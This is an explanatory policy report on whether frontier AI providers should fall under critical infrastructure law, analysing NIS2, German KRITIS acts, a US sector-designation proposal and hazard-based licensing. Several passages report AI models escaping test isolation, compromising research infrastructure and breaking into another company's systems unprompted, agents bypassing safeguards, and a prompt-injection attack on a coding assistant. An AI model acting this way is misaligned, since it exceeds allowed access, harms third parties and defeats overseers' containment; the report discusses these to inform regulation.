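# Should frontier AI providers be regulated as critical infrastructure operators?

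## Critical infrastructure law and the companies that build frontier AI

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public supply, safety, security or the economy. Examples are power grids, waterworks, hospitals, payment systems, telephone networks and, in more recent laws, data centres and cloud computing. Companies run many of these systems, and the state regulates how they protect them. The German abbreviation is KRITIS, for *kritische Infrastrukturen*. Two directives of December 2022 set the common rules across the European Union. NIS2 covers cybersecurity, and the CER Directive covers resilience against floods, sabotage and other disruptions.

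A frontier AI provider is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models and usually also serves them to customers. Critical infrastructure law was written for other kinds of businesses, but some people want to extend it to these providers because many firms now build products and procedures on their models, and because the models could do damage if misused. Whether the rules would fit depends on what they require and which companies they apply to.

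### Why states regulate infrastructure operators

When an electricity company loses a day's output, it loses that day's revenue, but its customers can lose much more. A hospital may have to cancel operations, and a cold store may have to throw away its stock. Because most of the damage falls on other people, an operator that considers only its own finances will tend to spend less on protection than the public would want. Customers can rarely correct this themselves, since they cannot inspect a substation and often have no second supplier. A fault in one sector also soon spreads to others, because telephone masts need power and card payments need telephone lines.

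Schmidt (2026), in *Das KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, traces the political pressure behind Germany's newest infrastructure law to the attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, sabotage on the railways and an arson attack on the energy supply of southern Berlin in early 2026. Before this law, a 2008 European directive covered only energy and transport, and consisted mainly of a notification procedure and a duty to write security plans. German rules covered nine sectors but dealt only with IT security, so there was no federal minimum standard for fences, guards, spare parts or emergency power.

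### The four duties

Infrastructure laws differ in detail, but four duties recur in them.

**Registration** comes after designation, the act or rule by which an operator or a sector becomes subject to the law. Germany mostly designates by rule. The interior ministry publishes categories of installation with a size threshold for each, and operators check their own installations against the list. The ministry can also add or exempt a single installation by individual decision. The German act, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (2026), gives an operator three months to register from the day its installation counts as critical. The operator must provide its name and contact details, the service it provides, the site and the area it supplies, its public internet address ranges and the types of critical components it uses. The other duties depend on registration because an authority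 cannot warn or inspect a company it does not know about.

A **security baseline** is the minimum set of measures that every covered operator must take. Under NIS2 it includes risk analysis, backups, access control, encryption, staff training and supplier security. The directive leaves most of the technical choices to the operator, who must match the effort to the risk. For physical protection, German law requires operators to analyse their risks at least every four years and base a resilience plan on that analysis, according to *KRITIS Ordinance* by the law firm CMS.

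**Incident reporting** rules require operators to notify an authority of serious disruptions in stages, with the first notice due within a day under NIS2. One company's report can warn others, and together the reports give the authority a fuller picture of attacks than any operator could assemble alone.

An **audit** checks that the measures exist and work, through certificates, outside examiners or visits by officials. NIS2 divides companies into essential entities, which authorities can inspect at any time, and important entities, which they can inspect only after signs that the company has broken the rules. Germany's strictest rules apply to operators of critical installations (*kritische Anlagen*), facilities that supply a critical service above a set threshold. These operators must prove at regular intervals that they comply.

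### How the European and German laws fit together

A directive binds governments, and each must turn it into national law before companies have to comply. Germany has done this in two acts, with a single ordinance to determine who is subject to the strictest rules in both.

| Instrument | Subject | Whom it reaches | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Cybersecurity | Essential and important entities in listed sectors, mostly by company size | Binds member states |
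| CER Directive | Resilience against all hazards | Critical entities that each member state identifies | Binds member states |
| BSI Act | Cybersecurity (carries out NIS2) | The NIS2 entities, with extra duties for operators of critical installations | New version of 2 December 2025 |
| KRITIS umbrella act | Physical resilience (carries out CER) | Operators of critical installations in ten sectors | In force since 17 March 2026, amended in July |
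| KRITIS ordinance | Categories and thresholds | Defines the critical installations for both acts | Draft of 26 May 2026 |

The BSI Act is named after the Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), the federal cybersecurity office. The BSI's partner for physical protection is the civil protection office, the Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz und Katastrophenhilfe (BBK).

A company that a member state identifies as critical under the CER Directive automatically becomes an essential entity under NIS2, provided it falls within the scope of NIS2. Under the German acts, whoever operates a critical installation is likewise a "particularly important entity" under the BSI Act, the German name for the essential class. As a result, a large group of companies has cybersecurity duties and a small group has heavier ones. The explanatory notes to the umbrella act, which Schmidt cites, give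 an estimate of about 1,700 critical installations. For the larger group, the government had used an estimate of 29,850 companies. By 1 July 2026, 19,058 had registered, according to Born (2026), in *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz*. The interior ministry does not consider the difference very significant, since the estimate came from statistics for 2019 to 2022.

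Roughly, the two German acts divide protection between IT systems, covered by the BSI Act, and buildings, machines and sites, covered by the umbrella act. The two areas overlap in practice. Schmidt gives the example of a flood in a server room, which is both a physical event and an IT failure. The umbrella act deals with part of the overlap by excluding events that are purely IT security incidents under the BSI Act from its definition of an incident. Schmidt still finds the two acts poorly coordinated, and attributes this mainly to the directives, which the EU did not draft as one project.

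Information technology and telecommunications is one of the ten sectors covered by the umbrella act, so operators there can hold critical installations. However, section 4 of the act, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, exempts them from most of its duties, including the duty of management to organise and monitor resilience measures. According to CMS, the exemption exists because special rules already apply to these operators, notably those of the BSI Act, and they must still register. If an AI company belonged to any of the ten sectors, it would most naturally be this one. German infrastructure law would then apply to it mainly through the BSI Act, and the umbrella act would add little beyond the duty to register.

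The ordinance determines who counts as an operator of a critical installation. The draft, the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Verordnung zur Bestimmung kritischer Anlagen nach dem KRITIS-Dachgesetz*, starts with the ten sectors and divides them into critical services. In the energy sector, for example, one critical service is the supply of electricity, which the draft splits into generation, transmission, distribution and trading. An annex lists kinds of installation and gives each a threshold, which usually corresponds to half a million people supplied. A battery park, which the older ordinance did not expressly mention, becomes critical once its capacity reaches the threshold. Its operator then has duties under both the umbrella act and the BSI Act, because the BSI Act uses the umbrella act's definition of a critical installation.

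The new ordinance is late. When CMS wrote its account, the hearings with industry were over and the ministries were still discussing the text with each other. Born's article of 24 August 2026 quotes an expectation that it would be adopted in the autumn, and no report of its adoption has come to light since. The 2016 ordinance still applies. Under its final provision, in lexmea's *BSI-Kritisverordnung* (2016), it lapses on the day the new one takes effect, a date the interior ministry must announce in the official gazette. According to a Bundestag committee report, the register of critical installations also passes from the BSI to the BBK on that day.

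Parliament has already amended the umbrella act once while the ordinance is pending. The act originally set 17 July 2026 as the earliest closing date for registration. An amendment published in the gazette on 28 July, as part of a statute mainly about abusive recognition of paternity, removed that date without replacing it. It also moved the BBK's deadline for publishing model resilience plans to eight months after the ordinance takes effect. Manuel Atug, a German specialist in infrastructure security quoted by Born, calls this an active breach of EU law because it leaves the CER Directive without effect in Germany. No court has ruled on this, but few operators can register an installation as critical under the new act until the ordinance defines which installations are critical. The general minimum requirements for physical protection are also missing. In November 2026, the Bundestag passed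 a separate Cybersecurity Act, for which the federal government plans 375 posts, as Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz mit 375 Stellen*.

Putting AI companies under "the KRITIS rules" would add them to an unfinished system. The cybersecurity rules are in force and thousands of companies are registered under them, but the physical protection rules so far consist of a statute with very little detail.

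### What a frontier AI provider does

The work has three parts, and they go wrong in different ways.

The company first trains the model by feeding an enormous quantity of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it performs its set tasks well. This runs on thousands of specialised chips and can take months, in data centres that the company owns or rents. If a training run is interrupted, the company loses time and money, but customers can keep using the existing model.

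A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Stealing a copy does not interrupt the owner's service, but it gives the thief a working model without the checks the company applies on its own servers, such as blocking certain users or watching for attempts to plan a cyberattack. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models, and they cannot recall the files once others have copied them.

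Serving, the part customers see, means running a model on a server to answer requests from people using a chat application or from companies' software using a programming interface. The provider may offer this itself or through a cloud company. Customers can buy access to Anthropic's models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, for instance. In that case, one firm makes the model and another runs the building and the machines. German law defines an operator as whoever has determining influence over the installation, so it is not obvious which of the two firms is the operator. An outage in serving is the kind of failure infrastructure law exists to address, because people lose a service they were using.

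In late 2026, the strongest models sold to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT and the ChatGPT application; and Google, which makes Gemini. Google is also a major cloud provider, so it can train, store and serve a model in its own data centers. Meta and SpaceX also train large models. The leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind.

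These companies already face some regulation. The EU AI Act has a category for the most capable systems, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in it if its training used enough computation. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the large-scale risks it could pose, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York and Illinois have followed with their own frontier AI laws. Much of this resembles the four duties of infrastructure law,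 but AI laws mainly address what a model might do or help someone do, while infrastructure laws mainly address what happens when a service stops.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether frontier AI providers "are critical infrastructure" may be asking about a label, a set of duties or a supervisor. German law already treats these separately, and existing cases show how loosely they can be connected.

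The label is the official classification of a service as critical. An American proposal to designate AI as an infrastructure sector is primarily a proposal to apply this label. The duties that come with the label vary. In Germany, an IT company with a critical installation has the label under the umbrella act, but that act requires it to do little more than register. Its heavier duties come from the BSI Act. A reader who knows only that a company has the label therefore knows almost nothing about what the company must do.

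A law can impose security duties on companies without classifying them as critical infrastructure operators. The German government expects only about 1,700 critical installations in the country, so most of the 19,058 companies on the NIS2 register cannot be operators of one. They must still meet a security baseline and report serious incidents. A chatbot may well be too unlike a waterworks to count as critical infrastructure, but that does not settle whether the company behind it should have to report the theft of its model weights. Legislators can also adopt some duties without others. They could sensibly want AI companies to report incidents and still consider the German audit rules useless for them.

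Lawmakers would also have to choose a supervisor. The umbrella act assigns each service to an authority that should understand it. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, supervises electricity and gas, the railway office supervises the federal railways, and the BSI supervises data storage and processing. It is harder to apply this principle to frontier AI, because the BSI knows network security and already covers cloud and data centre operators, while the AI Office already deals with the providers over the risks of their models. Finance offers a precedent for dividing supervision. A large bank can have critical installations and must register them under the umbrella act, but its rules on digital resilience come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the financial regulator BaFin enforces in Germany.

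## What makes an operator critical

A government can worry about a company for two different reasons. People may need what it supplies, such as water, and be harmed when the supply stops. Or the company may hold something dangerous, such as chlorine or a live virus, that could kill people if it leaked or someone stole it, even if few people would miss the company's products.

An operator has **supply-based criticality** when many people would lose something they need if its service stopped. It has **hazard-based criticality** when misuse, theft or loss of control of what it holds could cause great harm, even if no service stops. Many operators have both, such as the operator of a dam that generates electricity and can also flood a valley.

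An operator protects against a failure of supply by keeping spares, backups and perhaps a second site, whereas it limits a hazard by keeping the dangerous thing in as few places as possible and shutting down at the first sign of trouble. A frontier AI provider may have to choose between these approaches. A second copy of the model weights in another data centre shortens an outage but gives thieves another target. Taking a misbehaving model offline may be the safe course, but it interrupts service.

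### What European and German law count

The criteria in KRITIS and NIS2 mainly concern the supply of services. Germany's 2016 ordinance defines a critical service as one that supplies the general public and whose failure or impairment would cause serious shortages or endanger public safety. Danger counts under that definition only if it results from the service failing or being impaired. The CER Directive likewise requires member states to consider whether an incident would significantly disrupt an essential service. NIS2 usually applies only to companies above a certain size, but it covers some smaller ones because of their importance. Most of the tests for including them concern the effects of a disruption to their service.

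AG KRITIS's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) describes the German method in detail and criticizes the draft of the new ordinance. The group's roughly 42 members work with critical infrastructure as planners, operators, consultants, researchers or auditors. According to the group's account of the ministry's explanatory notes, the draft measures criticality by the number of people an installation supplies and treats the supply as either on or off. It disregards substitutes and the dependence of one sector on another. An installation does not become critical merely because another critical installation needs its services to run.

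AG KRITIS gives the example of a company that operates the central control technology for several critical installations. Its failure would affect all of them at once, yet the draft does not classify the company as critical. A model provider with a dozen grid operators among its customers would be in the same position. The German method is therefore narrower than the idea of supply-based criticality, because it counts the people an installation serves but leaves out the suppliers the installation depends on. AG KRITIS wants the interior ministry to designate such suppliers individually as long as the thresholds don't cover them.

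Members of AG KRITIS also object that Germany's umbrella act overlooks hazards. The act's sectors leave out the chemical industry, although it makes raw materials that farms and factories need and holds substances that could escape. A separate ordinance on major accidents addresses that danger, but according to AG KRITIS it does not cover process control technology, the computers and instruments that run a plant.

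The group makes the same case for large state-funded research facilities, including particle accelerators, research reactors and high-security biological laboratories. It considers them critical because of how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to other sectors, regardless of how many people they supply. They also attract spies. The group's members cannot see why a ground station for measuring the Earth should count as critical when a research reactor belonging to the same research community does not.

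NIS2 lists chemical manufacturers and research organisations, so many of them already have cybersecurity duties. But it selects them mainly by size, with very little regard for how dangerous their work is, and its definition of a research organisation excludes educational institutions unless a member state adds them. Hazard has some influence on the duties of companies in scope, which must guard against stolen data as well as outages.

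### If the models stopped

The claim that society would be crippled without frontier model services needs four premises:

1. Hospitals, utilities, banks and public offices use frontier models for work that the public cannot do without.
2. When a model becomes unavailable, they cannot carry on well enough with another provider's model, older software or their own staff.
3. So few providers serve so many of these users that one failure would hit a large part of them at once.
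4. Left to themselves, providers spend too little on preventing such a failure.

The fourth premise is the usual reason for regulating any infrastructure operator. The third has some support. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, which argues for treating AI as critical infrastructure, notes that a handful of companies control the models behind most AI tools and that their training data overlaps. It calls the correlated failures that can result "algorithmic monoculture", a term from the US standards agency NIST. Overlapping training data could cause several models to make the same error, but it would not make them all go offline together.

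Whether critical systems depend on frontier AI providers is disputed. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, a policy brief from early 2024, found that many of the most critical American systems, including water, power and pipelines, made little use of AI, but that applications were maturing quickly. By the summer of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation had listed uses in government, defence, finance, energy and software. But the list mixes old and new technology. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, grid researchers have long run machine learning on sensor data, and the transport department uses AI to predict flight delays. An outage at OpenAI would probably leave most of these systems working.

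The second premise matters most and has the least evidence. A survey finding that many civil servants use AI every day does not show what would happen if they lost access to it. Some would write their letters more slowly, but others may have dismissed the people who used to do the work, and the premise would hold for them. Settling this requires evidence of how much infrastructure operators actually depend on AI, which adoption figures do not provide.

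### If a model did harm

The other argument does not require a provider to have any customers. Its premises are these:

1. A frontier model could cause great harm in the hands of a thief or a malicious customer, or if it acted outside the limits its developer set.
2. The provider's own controls are the main thing preventing this, because people cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere without such controls.
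3. Left to themselves, providers protect too little.
4. Officials can tell which models are dangerous enough to regulate and what protection each one needs.

Evidence on the first premise has changed quickly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025) judged that the AI systems of the time probably did not threaten national security, but noted that OpenAI had raised its own risk ratings for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from low to medium within seven months. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

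The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also mentions real incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The evidence on terrorism rests more on expert judgement. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers, in their own reports, and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. As the title implies, nobody has yet carried one out. The premise is therefore well supported for cyberattacks but more speculative for weapons.

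Open weights complicate the second premise. Security rules for Anthropic or OpenAI cannot restrict the Chinese models that anyone can already download. If an open model can already carry out an attack, guarding a closed model adds little protection against it. Guarding closed models does give defenders time, however. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief window in which defenders can find and repair weaknesses before the same tools are widely available to attackers. On that view, even a lead of a few months is worth protecting, although the case for protecting it has to be made again for each generation of models.

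Few people now openly dispute that providers need outside rules. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government safety standards, arguing that technology companies cannot be left to write their own. OpenAI also wants governments to require developers, and the services that host models, to secure their systems. People who agree that outside rules are needed can still disagree about who should write them and how strict they should be.

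The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, disputes the fourth premise. It argues that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's capability for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework would have a government centre develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. If the institute is right, a law could require strong protection for dangerous models but leave officials unable to tell which models are dangerous.

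### Four cases

Neither argument covers everything that could go wrong at a provider, as four cases show.

| Case | On the supply argument | On the hazard argument |
|---|---|---|
| A week-long outage at one provider | Critical if users have no substitute | No new danger |
| Someone copies the weights, and the service continues | Nothing has failed | Critical |
| A dangerous model has no customers yet | Nobody depends on it | Critical |
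| A research reactor | Supplies few people | Critical |

A week-long Claude outage would do very little harm to customers who can switch to Gemini the same afternoon, but customers whose software works only with Claude may lose the week. Gemini would also need enough spare chips to take on millions of new users, or its own service would slow down. The German method accounts for neither factor. It would count every direct user as cut off, including those who had switched, and would leave out the patients of a hospital that relied on the model, because they don't use it directly. Under the hazard argument, an outage does little or no harm, though security staff may lose a tool for finding weaknesses while attackers keep theirs.

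If someone copied a model's weights, an uptime audit would show no disruption, yet the provider could not undo the loss by restoring a backup. Americans for Responsible Innovation places weight theft high on its list of threats, but describes it largely as a loss of property: developers spend billions on a model, and an adversary could exploit it or use it to build a competitor. Such a theft harms the developer and perhaps the country's technological lead, but it endangers the public only if the first premise of the hazard argument holds for that model.

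An AI model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of its research infrastructure and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test the models fully, but nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. A rule that counts users would give a model with no customers yet a score of zero. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the gaps in regulation.

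A research reactor supplies scientists with neutrons and sometimes hospitals with isotopes, so few people would notice if it closed for a week. Even if the KRITIS rules leave it out, Germany still licenses it under the Atomic Energy Act. That is a fair reply to AG KRITIS, but the group's point about chemical plants shows that a law about a dangerous substance may not cover the computers that control it. An AI law could have the same gap if it required tests of what a model can do but didn't restrict who can log in to the servers. The EU AI Act avoids this gap because its security duty covers both the model and its hardware.

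Some failures do not fit either argument well. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that in July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. No service had stopped and nobody had stolen a model. Here a large customer base made the hazard worse, because so many people had installed the tool and trusted it.

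### The American proposal to designate AI

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the president can add to them. On 20 August 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation published a report calling for an AI sector. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*), want the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead the work. Designation would bring the sector government help as well as duties.

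The basic US definition, from a 2001 statute, covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety. This definition is almost entirely supply-based, meaning that it judges criticality by the harm from losing a system. It therefore leaves out the harm that could follow from copying model weights, which neither incapacitates nor destroys anything.

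Since the statute does not say how to recognise a new sector, CISA proposed a test in 2021. As Americans for Responsible Innovation sets it out, a candidate must meet four conditions:

1. It groups assets, systems or networks that serve a shared purpose for government, society or the economy.
2. Disruption would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety.
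3. Existing rules and institutions do not manage the risks of the whole sector adequately.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

To show that AI is one sector, Kelly and Maksimov define it by its purpose, which is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. They include developers with their models and weights, data centres, makers of specialised chips, platforms that deliver models to customers, and power and communications lines built specifically for AI computing. This definition covers far more than frontier AI providers, and much of what it covers already belongs to the information technology, communications or energy sector.

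The wide definition makes it easier to show that disruption would be debilitating. The report describes large electrical transformers that take months or years to replace, internet exchanges that carry the traffic of many data centres, and Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. These are good reasons to protect this infrastructure, but much weaker reasons to regulate the company that trains the model. To show how disruption would affect users, the report relies on AI's spread through government, the armed forces and business. The availability of substitutes weakens this argument, as it does the supply argument in general.

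Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no existing authority governs AI's risks at the necessary scale and that AI has unique vulnerabilities. It names poisoned training data, the theft of weights, the dependence of many products on a few models, and distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Theft and distillation don't interrupt service, so including them extends a test about disruption to hazards and commercial losses.

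Federal oversight has also developed since August. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that one new bill, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The gap in the rules is therefore narrower than the report suggests, though Congress has not put much of the practice that now fills it into law.

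The argument about coordination is the most persuasive of the four. A company will defend its own property, but it has little reason to map weaknesses across the industry and cannot collect intelligence on foreign hackers, whereas a government can do both. This justifies sharing information with AI companies, which would place little burden on them, but heavier duties need a separate justification.

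### Two refusals, and a sprawling category

Space systems and the bioeconomy (industries that work with living organisms and biological materials) have already been considered as new critical infrastructure sectors, but neither was added. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a body created by Congress, recommended designating space systems, citing attacks and espionage against them and other sectors' dependence on satellites. CISA proposed evaluating both candidates, but the president's 2024 memorandum renewing the list of sectors included neither. Officials explained that space was already too much a part of many sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

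Americans for Responsible Innovation says officials refused to give space and the bioeconomy their own sectors because both already had regulators, whereas AI has no equivalent regulator and does have unique threats. This is a reasonable answer to what officials said about the bioeconomy, but it doesn't address their reason for refusing space, which applies rather well to AI. Maksimov told Johnson that AI would be "so prevalent across different infrastructure" that the lead agency must be able to coordinate across every department. Officials cited much the same prevalence in 2024 when they refused space a sector of its own. Europeans drew the opposite conclusion. NIS2 lists space, and AG KRITIS welcomes it as a new sector in the German draft. The American refusals may therefore reflect how Washington divides up its departments more than any general principle.

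The Mercatus Center argues that almost anything can count as critical because the statute sets no outer limit. CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes cosmetics, perfume and vehicle paint, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos, hotels and the country's 2.1 million office and retail buildings. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors account for more than half of the American economy. The Mercatus brief concerns rules for AI used inside infrastructure and appeared before anyone had proposed an AI sector, but its criticism also applies to that proposal.

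The list is this broad because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government wanted agencies and companies to share warnings, and including too many companies does little harm for that purpose. The breadth became a problem when Congress began attaching duties to the same list, as it did in 2022 with a law on reporting cyber incidents. The Mercatus Center expects this to spread regulators too thin, leave companies unsure whether they are covered, and extend rules meant for a few vital systems to most of the economy. It prefers a short list of "systemically important" infrastructure with explicit criteria, an idea the original Solarium commission proposed in 2020.

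The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation is partly targeted, since it would identify systemically important entities within the AI sector and give them priority. But it would also place the whole sector, including chip factories, under the 2022 reporting law. If the concern is frontier models, a list of the few companies that make them would address it with much less regulation of other companies.

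A new sector may be unnecessary. Data centres already belong to the information technology sector, as Mercatus Center notes. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that he expects at least the frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, either through a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology and telecommunications. He also expects departments to fight over who leads, and said that space and cloud companies had made similar cases for designation. Hayden's prediction implies that the models are not covered yet, so it doesn't support the view that nothing needs to change. It does show that the federal government could cover them without accepting the report's definition of a sector.

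### Laws on dangerous materials

The hazard argument is stronger than the supply argument. Tests and an actual break-in support its main premise, at least for cyberattacks, while the supply argument still lacks evidence that users could not manage without a given provider. The hazard argument also gives a sensible result when someone copies the weights or a model has no customers. If danger is the better reason to regulate, laws on nuclear material, pathogens and weapons are closer precedents than critical infrastructure law.

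Infrastructure law generally lets a company build what it likes and attaches duties once enough people rely on it. Laws on dangerous materials instead classify a material by the harm it could do, set safeguards for each class, and often require permission to hold it at all. The US Department of Energy, for example, sorts its nuclear facilities by whether a release could do serious harm beyond the site, across the site or only close by. American biosafety levels run from one to four, and a laboratory that handles Ebola needs equipment and procedures that a school laboratory does not.

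*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal that circulated in November, applies this approach to AI. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

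Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards fit each model's level and protect it from theft and misuse. They would oversee only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. A third part of the proposal would require contractors providing AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to assess and test their systems before deployment and disclose known risks. Those who knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

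Such a scheme would protect a model regardless of how many people used it, even if no one did. It would not cover a week-long outage, so addressing one would require a separate rule.

The weak point is measuring what a model can do. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned five months earlier that the necessary evaluation methods do not exist, and six months is little time to develop them. A model's abilities have to be inferred from tests, and they can grow after the test if someone gives the model better tools. That makes them harder to measure than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh. Pathogens are a closer comparison, since they too are easy to copy once stolen, and biosafety officers assign levels by expert judgement about each organism and the work a laboratory plans to do with it. A similar rough scale seems possible for AI, though companies will dispute where their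 models belong on it.

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, a related bill introduced in Congress by Senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. This is closer to the law on dangerous materials than to anything in NIS2. But a licence that applied only at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models caused the damage during internal testing. The unsigned framework would cover that stage, since its examiners would review safeguards while the company was still building the model.

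## Whether NIS2 and the German rules already cover AI model providers

NIS2 and the German acts have no category for AI models. A company that sells access to a model has duties under them today only if its service fits a category meant for other digital businesses.

The European Union's NIS2 directive, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), lists 18 sectors in two annexes. Annex I, for sectors of high criticality, includes cloud computing, data centres and managed IT services. Annex II includes online search engines and research organisations. According to *Europe's new cyber rules* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, a company is automatically covered if it works in a listed sector and is large enough. Each model provider must therefore decide whether it is covered, and an authority may later disagree.

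Cloud and data centre companies must give their details to a national authority for a register kept by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The directive gives authorities, but not the public, the right to consult this register, so outsiders can't look up how OpenAI or Anthropic has classified itself. The European Commission's digital chief said the EU was engaging "closely" with these companies over risks to critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *EU engages 'closely' with frontier models on cyber risk, digital chief says*, but such talks don't determine a company's legal category.

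### Cloud computing

The cloud category is the most likely fit. NIS2 defines a cloud computing service by several features, and its preamble, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, explains each one. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it cannot override the articles.

| Feature in the definition | Meaning in the preamble | Paid access to a model through a programming interface |
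|---|---|---|
| "On-demand administration" | Customers obtain capacity themselves, without dealing with the provider's staff | Doubtful |
| "Broad remote access" | Customers connect over a network from phones, laptops and other devices | Yes |
| "Scalable and elastic pool" | The provider assigns and releases resources as demand changes | Yes |
| "Shareable computing resources" | Many users share the same equipment, with separate processing for each | Yes |

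The first feature is doubtful because customers don't rent or configure a server. They open an account, choose a model and pay for the amount of text it processes. If they send a hundred times as many requests the next day, the provider's software assigns more chips, up to a limit, without any employee's involvement. On a narrow reading, these customers buy answers and never administer computing capacity.

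The preamble to NIS2 supports a wider reading. It counts software, applications and services as computing resources, and it lists Software as a Service (programs that customers use over the internet) as a form of cloud computing. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, a later EU law on product security, confirms that NIS2 applies to Software as a Service (Prighter, *Recital 12*). Customers of an online accounting program don't see the servers either, so it is hard to explain why a model would not be a cloud service if that program is one.

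The definition of a cloud service must have some limit, however. NIS2 lists search engines, online marketplaces and social networks separately, although they too run software on shared machines for millions of remote users. If that were enough to make them cloud services, the separate entries would be largely redundant. The requirement of on-demand administration seems to distinguish cloud services from these others. A business customer who creates access keys, sets spending limits and reserves capacity administers something, but someone asking a chat application for a recipe does not. A chat application that searches the web might instead count as an online search engine.

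Legal commentary doesn't settle the matter. According to BvD's *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, Germans have long understood cloud computing as renting shared, flexible IT capacity, and the European definition may require them to revise that view. The law firm CMS describes a cloud service as one that scales across several servers and usually charges by use. APIs fit this description better than flat monthly chat subscriptions, although NIS2 has no condition about payment.

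The European Commission's proposal for a *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes cloud computing as supplying the computing power, software components and interfaces that AI needs. This suggests that cloud and AI are separate layers, but the passage describes two industries and does not define either for NIS2 purposes. Overall, a paid interface for businesses is probably a cloud computing service, while the case for a consumer chat application is weaker.

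### Managed services and data centres

NIS2 defines a managed service provider as one whose services relate to the "installation, management, operation or maintenance" of customers' IT systems, through "assistance or active administration" on the customer's premises or remotely. Ordinary access to a model doesn't meet this definition, because the model provider runs its own system and doesn't work on the customer's.

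A provider that sells AI agents may meet NIS2's definition of a managed service provider. If its agent logs in to a customer's servers, installs updates and restarts failed programs, the provider is doing the job of an IT contractor. If the agent also manages the customer's cybersecurity risks, the provider could be a managed security service provider, which NIS2 lists separately. But if the customer builds the agent and buys only the model's answers, the customer is administering its own systems.

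A data centre service provides buildings for the "centralised accommodation, interconnection and operation" of IT equipment, along with power and cooling. A company that rents data centre space to AI developers clearly offers such a service, but a developer that runs its own chips in its own data centre probably does not, because the preamble excludes "in-house corporate data centres" that a company owns and operates for its own purposes.

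The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this exclusion appears only in the preamble, not in the definition, and sees no exception for corporate groups. A subsidiary that runs data centres only for its parent is still providing a service to another company, so it is likely to be in scope. An AI company that moves its data centres into a subsidiary could therefore bring them under NIS2 without intending to.

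### Size and the exceptions to it

The leading frontier AI providers are far above the minimum size for NIS2. Simmons & Simmons say the calculation covers the whole group, so a small European office of a large American company still meets the minimum.

Size also affects how a company is classed. A large company in an Annex I category is an essential entity, while one in Annex II is normally only an important entity. A large model provider would therefore face closer supervision if it were classed as a cloud company than if it were classed as a search engine provider or a research organisation.

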